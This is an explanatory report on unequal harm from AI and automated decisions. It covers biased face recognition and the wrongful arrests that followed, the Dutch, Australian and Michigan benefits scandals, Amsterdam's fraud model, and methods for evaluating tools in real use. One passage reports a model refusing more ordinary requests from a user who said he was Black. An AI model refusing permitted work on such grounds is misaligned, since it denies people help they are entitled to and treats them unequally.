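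An empty text box favours users who are good at describing their problem, because they have to decide which facts matter and how to arrange them. A nurse who writes to a clinic's chatbot will therefore probably get better advice than a patient who has never had to describe an illness in writing, even if the chatbot would answer the same message in the same way for both. Chatbots that ask questions, like those in Breda and colleagues' trial, may reduce this advantage.

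These explanations are plausible, but the studies of biographies and wording did not test them. Testing them would require training the same model twice with one factor changed, which few people outside the large AI companies can afford.

### Face recognition since "Gender Shades"

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's "Gender Shades" tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found it did worst on darker-skinned women. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits their work with prompting official US tests of face recognition. In 2019, NIST reported that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. Face recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing gender, so comparing the 2018 and 2019 error rates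 directly doesn't measure progress.

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold produces more correct matches and more false ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures the effect of this choice in the Cognitec software that British police used to search custody photographs. The test used 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In the table, a false positive is a search that returns a match although the person is not in the database.

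| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. Reporting the rates by race and by sex separately would have obscured much of this difference, because Black men had few false positives. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers' photographs, 9% of the white volunteers' and 2% of the Asian volunteers'.

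The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a success rate of over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the imbalance appears. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Trained staff must check every match before anyone acts on it, but the laboratory did not test how many false matches they catch.

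Newer software can do much better. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says the laboratory found no significant demographic variation in Idemia's replacement software, which identified the right person in 100% of searches. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026. The police were still using the 2020 version of Cognitec's software, even though the company had updated it several times since, much as some hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model.

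Some current face recognition software still has much higher error rates for some groups than for others. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, reports broad gains in accuracy since 2017. But it also includes results for an algorithm that, at one fixed threshold, wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland and once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often, if both were born in Ghana.

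The remedy depends on the type of error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor photography causes many false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Better lighting at a police station would help the software recognise the right person but would do little to stop it confusing two strangers.

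### Would real users see the same gaps?

The face recognition tests used photographs of real people, whereas the main language model studies used invented users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, may exaggerate stereotypes and so inflate the results. Few real people would introduce themselves as Alexei does in one of them: "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" But chatbots that remember earlier conversations may store a user's job, town and schooling, so a model can receive a biography that the user never typed.

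Invented users can also make the gaps look too small. They ask complete questions, whereas real users with little education or limited English may leave out facts and misread the reply. Xu and colleagues checked their results against 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that lost more content on the invented prompts generally lost more on the real posts too. This supports their ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that real people with low health literacy get worse answers.

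Gaps may also shrink as models improve, but these results don't establish a trend. Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower when told that the user was a less educated Iranian, while the 2026 medical studies found differences of one percentage point and about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. However, the newer studies changed the wording of the question and never told the model where the user came from or how long they had spent at school. GPT-4, which is older than Claude 3 Opus, showed almost no gap on the same test as Claude 3 Opus. A deployer could easily afford the roughly 9,000 requests needed to run all 1,817 questions through a current model under the five conditions in the first table.

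### Repairs that researchers have tested

Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question before passing it on. It changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen" and arranged rambling case histories under headings. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.4% for the low-literacy style and from 83.4% to 83.9% for the expert style. The measured gap halved, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true gap may not have changed. The gains are still useful, because low-literacy users now got the accuracy that had previously required expert instructions.

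Rewriting can also introduce new errors. If a patient tells the clinic's chatbot that she feels "a bit funny" since starting a new pill, a rewriter might change this to "mild dizziness", and the emergency filter would then assess a symptom she never reported. The clinic could reduce this risk by running the filter on both versions and flagging the message if either looks urgent, but the nurse would get more false alarms.

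A deployer can also withhold personal details that the model doesn't need. Gemma evaded 4% of requests written in standard English without a biography and 29% of requests from a user who said he was Black, though his race had no bearing on the task. This won't work for every detail, since the clinic's chatbot should account for a patient taking a blood thinner.

Xu and colleagues told the models to keep the medical content the same however the user writes, explain it in the user's own style and include practical next steps. The loss of content fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, and by less for GPT-5.4 and Llama. These averages combine all the wordings, so they don't show whether the gap between users narrowed. DeepSeek, which had been the best of the five models, got worse overall, as its score worsened in 892 of 4,320 answers and improved in 683. A clinic that ran DeepSeek and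 copied the instruction because it had worked for Claude would have given its patients less information than before.

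## Why does the same error harm some people more?

A model can be equally accurate for everyone and still do far more harm to some people than to others. One group may go through more automated checks and so experience more errors, or have less money and help to deal with an error. Officials may act on a result before anyone has checked it. Afterwards, some people have little *recourse*, which is the practical ability to get a decision explained and corrected, and to be compensated for the harm.

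### More checks, more false accusations

Suppose a benefits office screens 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It therefore flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, the same numbers as the clinic's emergency filter. Each of the 495 honest claimants may go without rent money until somebody clears them.

Suppose the office screens most people once a year but screens the residents of one poor district twice. The software is equally accurate everywhere. For every 1,000 honest people, it makes 50 false accusations a year in the rest of the city and 100 in the district. If the errors are independent, an honest person's chance of at least one false accusation over five years is 23% in the rest of the city and 40% in the district. Someone who never needs benefits runs no risk. An auditor who compared error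 rates per claim would find no difference between the district and the rest of the city.

Extra checks can also make fraud in a district look more common than it is. If 1% of claims are fraudulent everywhere, the office catches 18 frauds per 1,000 people in the district and 9 in the rest of the city. A model trained on those records could rate the district's residents as twice as risky, and the office might then check them even more.

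Real groups have faced this imbalance. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all Dutch applications for childcare allowance in 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax authority was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). In Rotterdam, a welfare fraud score disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas before the city dropped it (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*). According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam officials said they had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

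### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Extra checks did so much damage in the Netherlands because they were followed by the tax authority stopping parents' childcare allowance and reclaiming money it had already paid. NL Times (2020), reporting on a parliamentary inquiry, said that from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs. It gave no reasons for stopping the allowance, and it also regarded dual nationality as suspicious.

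Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authority used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake. The model adapted as it processed more cases, and Amnesty International found no meaningful human oversight of this learning. Its scores determined which applications a civil servant would check for mistakes, under rules that could treat a small mistake as fraud.

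A lack of savings can increase the harm a mistake does, as one couple's case in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) illustrates. The tax office ruled that the mother, Gerda, had committed fraud and told the couple to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. A family with €30,000 in the bank could have paid at once, avoided the penalties and contested the ruling later.

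Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal. The courts might have removed some of these children anyway, so the number doesn't measure how many families the tax authority broke up. But a debt that takes a family's whole income can plausibly contribute to such a decision. Of the 722 families that had asked for help by early 2024, only 30 had obtained more visiting rights and only 23 had their children back home.

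A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the tax authority had acted unlawfully, that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, and that the courts had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

### Verdicts without a check in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. It did this mainly through *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount in every fortnight of her claim. A colleague who earned A$1,000 every fortnight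 would get a correct result. The error therefore fell on people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The woman might have to find payslips several years old to prove that she owed nothing.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. According to The New Daily (2023), it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, which averages about A$2,000 each. Some households could repay that from savings, but many people on benefits have none. A royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,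 requiring urgent reform*. The commission said people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically. The system also checked claims going back six years. By August 2015 it had produced 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The agency reviewed the accusations, reversed most of them and promised $20.8 million in refunds.

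InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state has acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings no person had reviewed were wrong. Software doesn't have to be unusually bad to produce such a rate. In the benefits office above, 85% of the flags are false, and about 93% would be if only 0.4% of claims were fraudulent. Such flags can still be useful as a list of claims to check, but Michigan treated them as findings of fraud.

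### How much of the blame belongs to AI?

| Scheme | Software | People affected | What followed a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | More than 400,000 | Debt notices and debt collectors |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | About 50,000 | Automatic fraud findings and fines |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning risk model | Tens of thousands | Check by a civil servant, then demands for repayment |

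Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Only the Dutch scheme used machine learning, and the journalist Heikkilä puts the number of its victims in the tens of thousands. A better model would not have helped the Australians, because their government wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

The Dutch model was partly responsible for which families suffered. If the tax authority had chosen parents at random, the same rules would still have ruined families, but fewer of them would have been of foreign descent. The law, the tax authority and the courts made the harm severe. BTW Media makes a similar point, saying that the findings of the 2024 inquiry do not support blaming a single technical cause.

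Automation made the Australian and American mistakes affect many more people. Caseworkers who averaged incomes by hand would have reached fewer people before a tribunal or a journalist noticed the error. If an agency replaced its crude rules with an accurate model but kept the automatic fines, it would accuse fewer innocent people but harm each of them just as much.

### How a face match becomes an arrest

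Face recognition does use machine learning, and there too the harm depends on what people do with the result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, who is suing over his arrest. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the police's steps, which are so far only allegations:

1. **2 November 2023.** A man tries to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The next day, an officer photographs a computer screen showing the security footage.
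2. **15 December.** A sergeant at the sheriff's office reports that face recognition gave a "93% match" with Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away. The investigator phones Dillon, who says that he has never been to the town and has a scar from his hairline to his nose.
3. **10 January 2024.** The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, picks Dillon from six photographs. The police never show them to the child.
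4. **12 January.** Licence plate cameras have no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime.
5. **1 August.** A judge signs an arrest warrant. The application mentions the match and the manager's choice, but leaves out Dillon's denial, his address 300 miles away and the licence plate search.

The photo line-up depended on the face recognition match, so it was not a separate piece of evidence. Face recognition software looks for the faces most similar to the culprit's. If the culprit is not in the database, it may return an innocent lookalike, and a witness who remembers the culprit is then likely to pick the lookalike too. The police had chosen the other five photographs for their resemblance to Dillon, which made him stand out even more. According to the complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches,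 and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. The licence plate search was independent of the software, and it pointed towards Dillon's innocence.

The 93% figure probably added to the confusion, because it measures how similar two images are, not how likely they are to show the same person. Florida's state database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If software wrongly matched one image in a million, searching all of them would still return about 38 wrong faces.

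Software at the West Fargo police department in North Dakota linked a fake ID used by a bank fraud suspect to a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A detective in neighbouring Fargo used this lead to seek a warrant. According to her lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps had never been to North Dakota and did not look like the woman in the security footage. FindLaw notes that prosecutors and a judge also accepted that there was enough evidence to arrest her, so they did not catch the mistake either.

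Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. The software was not the only reason she was held so long, since Tennessee first held her over alleged probation violations. But once she reached North Dakota, a court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. With the money, she could have left jail that autumn and looked for proof of her innocence from home. She was released only after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. By then she had lost her home and her car. Dillon spent one night in jail because he could borrow money and pledge his truck as security.

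Jalil Richardson had a similar experience in 2026. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, accused him of a car theft after an "85 percent" match, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Lost Everything’* reports that he was at work 400 miles away at the time of the theft. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

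Richardson is Black, as were seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in a Washington Post investigation that Fortune (2025) describes. Several causes could produce that pattern. Some software makes more false matches for Black faces, as the previous section described, and Fortune also reports that police place cameras disproportionately in Black and brown neighbourhoods. Eight cases can't show how much each cause matters. The 15 known arrests don't give an error rate either, because the number of searches is unknown and some arrests have surely gone unreported. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (ACLU, 2026) lists the states with known cases but leaves out Kentucky, where a man has since won the right to sue over his arrest.

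Fargo's police chief admitted errors in March 2026 and issued new rules, listed in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, a commander must approve and record each search, and a state or federal agency must run it, not another police department. These rules control who searches and with what software, but they would do more for someone like Lipps if they also required a detective to establish, before seeking a warrant, whether the suspect had been in the state.

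### Getting a mistake put right

Suppose that, in the benefits office, half of the wrongly accused people with savings and fluent English appeal, but only a tenth of those with neither do. If nine in ten appeals succeed in each group, 45% of the first group and 9% of the second get the accusation withdrawn, even though the appeals body treats everyone who appeals equally.

In Michigan, the state auditor found that many people accused of fraud could not appeal in time because the agency had failed to notify them properly in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases. This suggests that many people who missed the chance to appeal would have won, though it does not show that 92% of all the accusations were false, because innocent people are more likely to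 appeal.

Compensation took even longer. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, after the victims had waited nearly nine years (University of Michigan, 2024). It covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. The lawyers' list had about 8,100 names, although the system had accused about 40,000 people without human supervision, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement averaged less than $2,500 for each person on the list, before legal fees.

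Australians could appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept sending notices to everyone else. The scheme continued until a court case in 2019. The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. According to SBS, the royal commission later decided that a further compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead. Someone who lost money to Robodebt in 2016 and has since found work would get nothing from higher payments.

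People arrested after a false face match can sue, with mixed results. Detroit paid one man $300,000. Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face match led to a line-up in which a carjacking victim picked her out. A judge dismissed her suit in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fargo has denied Lipps's claims and asked a court to dismiss her $10 million suit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

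The Kentucky case may help future plaintiffs. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail over a fraudulent cheque, although he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet decided whether the detective is liable. Police might also argue that a witness who picked a lookalike from a line-up had corroborated the match. Detroit's rules no longer allow an arrest based only on a face match and a line-up.

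### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should examine. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, for a larger share of the applications it investigated to be incorrect, and to avoid bias. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, which did not include gender or ethnic background. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand applicants' bank statements and visit their homes.

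Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's documents and had it run further tests. The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

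The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and everyone else worse by the other three. The measures conflict because the share of applicants counted as worth investigating in the data differed between the groups. The percentages imply that it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. A model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise all four measures when these shares differ. The shares may also be biased, since they depend on human judgements about who deserved investigation.

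The city chose to equalise the third measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases of applicants with a Western nationality counted for more if the applicant had deserved an investigation and for less if not, and the city did the reverse for applicants with a non-Western nationality. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. Afterwards that gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

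The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without finding a noticeably higher share of incorrect applications. One reason was that more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. Raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the bias. The city ended the project in November 2023.

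People who worked on Smart Check disagreed about whether the city should have attempted it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed its promising early results had vindicated the city's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city, was appalled by the idea of scoring every welfare applicant.

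Either man could cite the end of the pilot in his favour. A supporter can point out that the city measured the harm and stopped within months, while Robodebt ran for more than four years. A critic can reply that a rich and careful city spent years on the problem and still could not predict whom its model would treat unfairly. The critic's argument is stronger for this model, because the repair failed when the model was used on new applicants. However, the pilot covered only three months of applications, so chance may explain some of the reversal. De Zwart's deeper objection would apply even to an accurate model, so no pilot could answer it.

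### Are caseworkers any better?

Ending an automated system leaves the decisions to people, who also discriminate. Before Smart Check existed, Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. An auditor can test software for bias by rerunning the same thousand applications with one detail changed, but can't do the same with a caseworker, who would remember the first round. To find out whether software improves on human decisions, researchers need to compare the two directly, as in the child-protection experiment in the next section.

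Governments also have good reasons to look for fraud. Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Money lost to fraud can't go to people who have lost their jobs. But slow fraud investigations also hurt honest claimants. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Politicians from both parties had also urged the agency to pay quickly during the pandemic, according to its *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023).

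Fraud control can remain affordable with human review. Suppose each fraudulent claim would cost the benefits office $5,000, and checking a flag takes $100 worth of a caseworker's time. Checking all 585 flags would cost $58,500 and stopping the 90 frauds would save $450,000, leaving $391,500. If the caseworkers wrongly confirm one in ten of the false flags, about 50 honest people will face an accusation instead of 495. The office could use some of the money left over to help those 50 appeal, and it should keep paying all 585 claimants until a caseworker has looked at their files.

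## How can failures be measured in real use?

A benefits office that adds human review still has to find out whether its caseworkers clear innocent claimants. Experiments with invented claims can't settle this, because caseworkers may behave differently when they have a full queue and are deciding real families' claims. The office needs evidence from its own work, which it can collect in steps, starting with the one that puts the fewest people at risk.

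| Step | What happens | Failures it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model processes live cases, but staff don't see its output | Errors on local cases, missing data, too many alerts | How staff react |
| Supervised pilot | A few people use the model while others watch and check | Confusing screens, slow replies, advice that comes too late | Small effects on outcomes |
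| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the model | Harm or benefit compared with existing practice | Rare harms and slow changes |
| Staged rollout | Sites or teams get the model in turn | Overload, differences between sites | Harms that take years to appear |
| Continued monitoring | Everyone uses the model and the deployer keeps counting | Rare harms, faulty updates, changes in the cases | What would have happened without the model |

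Running Epic's first sepsis model silently at each hospital, with its predictions hidden from doctors, could have exposed its weak performance before any doctor relied on it. A silent trial could also have shown how many photographs the Thai eye-screening system would reject, but only watching nurses at work would reveal how they dealt with the patients whose photographs were rejected.

### People, the model, and people with the model

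A trial should ideally compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. In the team-error example, 5% of answers were wrong when the clinic's chatbot worked alone, and 12.5% were wrong when a nurse checked its answers. Suppose nurses who write every answer themselves get 15% wrong. A trial of nurses with and without the chatbot would show an improvement of 2.5 percentage points. Also testing the chatbot alone would show a possible improvement of 10 points, most of which is lost in the checking step.

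Few deployers can test a model by letting it decide alone. Running it silently can show how well it would have done when the right answer becomes known later, but not when the decision changes what happens. For example, nobody learns how a child would have fared after the opposite decision. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing a person deciding alone, a person deciding with an algorithm's advice, and the algorithm deciding alone. Ben-Michael's team applied it to a trial of a judge who made decisions with and without such advice.

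### Why effects change as users learn

Over a hundred days of using an alert, a nurse may learn when to trust it, or she may stop reading it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. In it, a chain of clinics measures how many emergencies its nurses recognise in the sixth month of a trial.

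| Nurses | Emergencies recognised in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the filter | 80% |
| Got the filter for the first time that month | 88% |
| Had the filter from the start | 83% |
| Had the filter for five months, then lost it | 76% |

- The **immediate effect** is 88 − 80, a gain of 8 points.
- The **habituation effect** is 83 − 88, a loss of 5 points from repeated use.
- The **global effect** is 83 − 80, a gain of 3 points. It always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
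- The **skilling effect** is 76 − 80, a loss of 4 points. The nurses now do worse without the filter than if they had never used it.

A one-day trial would have shown a gain of 8 points, but the clinics would have got 3. The figures don't explain the decline, so the clinics would have to ask the nurses whether they had begun to trust the filter too much or to ignore it. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, the remedy would be for nurses to practise on invented messages before handling real ones. The skilling effect matters whenever the software breaks down.

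Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. With five periods, there are ten schedules, including four late starts and four early stops. Comparing people within the same period prevents a flu season or growing experience from looking like an effect of the tool.

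Many trials instead decide by chance, case by case, whether to show the advice. The same nurse then works with and without it, and carries her habits from one case to the next. Suppose she makes yes-or-no decisions and gradually follows the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the case-by-case design underestimates the global effect by:

(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)*b*

Here, *p* is the share of cases with advice, *m* is how often the advice is right, and *b* is how much constant exposure raises her chance of following it. If *p* is 50%, *m* is 90% and *b* is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the gain in correct decisions by 8 percentage points. If false alarms instead lead her to ignore advice that is usually right, the trial overstates the benefit.

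The stepped design needs many participants. In one set of simulations, with *b* at 10 points, it gave a more accurate overall estimate than the case-by-case design only when there were more than about 830 decision-makers. A smaller organisation could give the tool to a random half of its staff for the whole trial, then take it away from some of them at the end to check for lost skills. Wang and Baiocchi's mathematics also assumes an unchanging model that recommends a single decision. A chatbot that writes long answers and adapts to its user doesn't meet that assumption, although its users' habits will change too.

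### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tries to connect laboratory tests with evidence from users. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks claimed capabilities, red teaming has people try to make the application fail, and field testing studies regular use.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot. The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious ones. In one, a chatbot had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another was to plan meals around a user's dietary needs, and a third was to give accurate travel advice.

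NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows can't be compared because the applications and tasks differ. Within a row, risk scores varied widely with the level of testing. The travel application looked almost free of risk when tested with five fixed questions, but people ran into more problems. The meal planner did worst on its fixed questions, which included requests for nut-free and gluten-free recipes. Its field testers' answers were equivalent to a risk of 2.03, while trained annotators who read the field conversations scored them at 3.56. Some users may have missed problems that the annotators saw, though the two groups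 answered different questions.

Annotators reviewed 508 conversations in all. Of the 267 calibrated judgements, 49 (18%) were that an application had broken a rule. Some testers were trying to cause failures, so this is not the failure rate an ordinary user would encounter.

ARIA's field testing also differs from real use. People answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to cook the suggested meal, which can't show whether anyone had an allergic reaction. NIST wants field testing to show whom an application helps or harms, but the example scores don't distinguish between groups of users.

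The published ARIA results still come from a small pilot. In 2024 a NIST speaker described field tests with several thousand people, according to the National Academies. The programme's web page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, presents documents for version 0.1. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says that ARIA does not certify products and that later rounds will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they can accept. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that a two-day ARIA exercise found 139 new ways to break AI systems, and that NIST never released the results.

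### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then intern for one, treat most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the officer may open, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision.

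The first version gave advice only on request. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions. The second version ran automatically. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda ran it for all its officers but showed its advice to only a random half of them.

Staff who watched officers at work during the first month found that replies had slowed because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also found that officers often left red warnings unresolved, so it had colleagues coach them and showed each officer how they compared with the rest. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

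A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, which imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

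*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger test of patient outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation. From April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

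Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment therefore reversed the direction of the result. Some adjustment was necessary because patients at some clinics were split unevenly between the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. Even after adjustment, the trial did not establish that the tool helped patients recover.

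A benefit is still possible, because the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned for a tool that would halve the failures. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes better when officers had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, and this time nobody coached or rewarded them for using the tool.

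The control group may also have been unusual, because the trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier rollout ended. If the researchers ignored past use when they assigned officers, about half of the control group had recently used the tool. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check raised a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers using the tool, which suggests that they were learning from it. If they kept what they learned, the control group would have performed better and the tool's benefit would have looked smaller. A trial with only two groups can't separate out this skilling effect.

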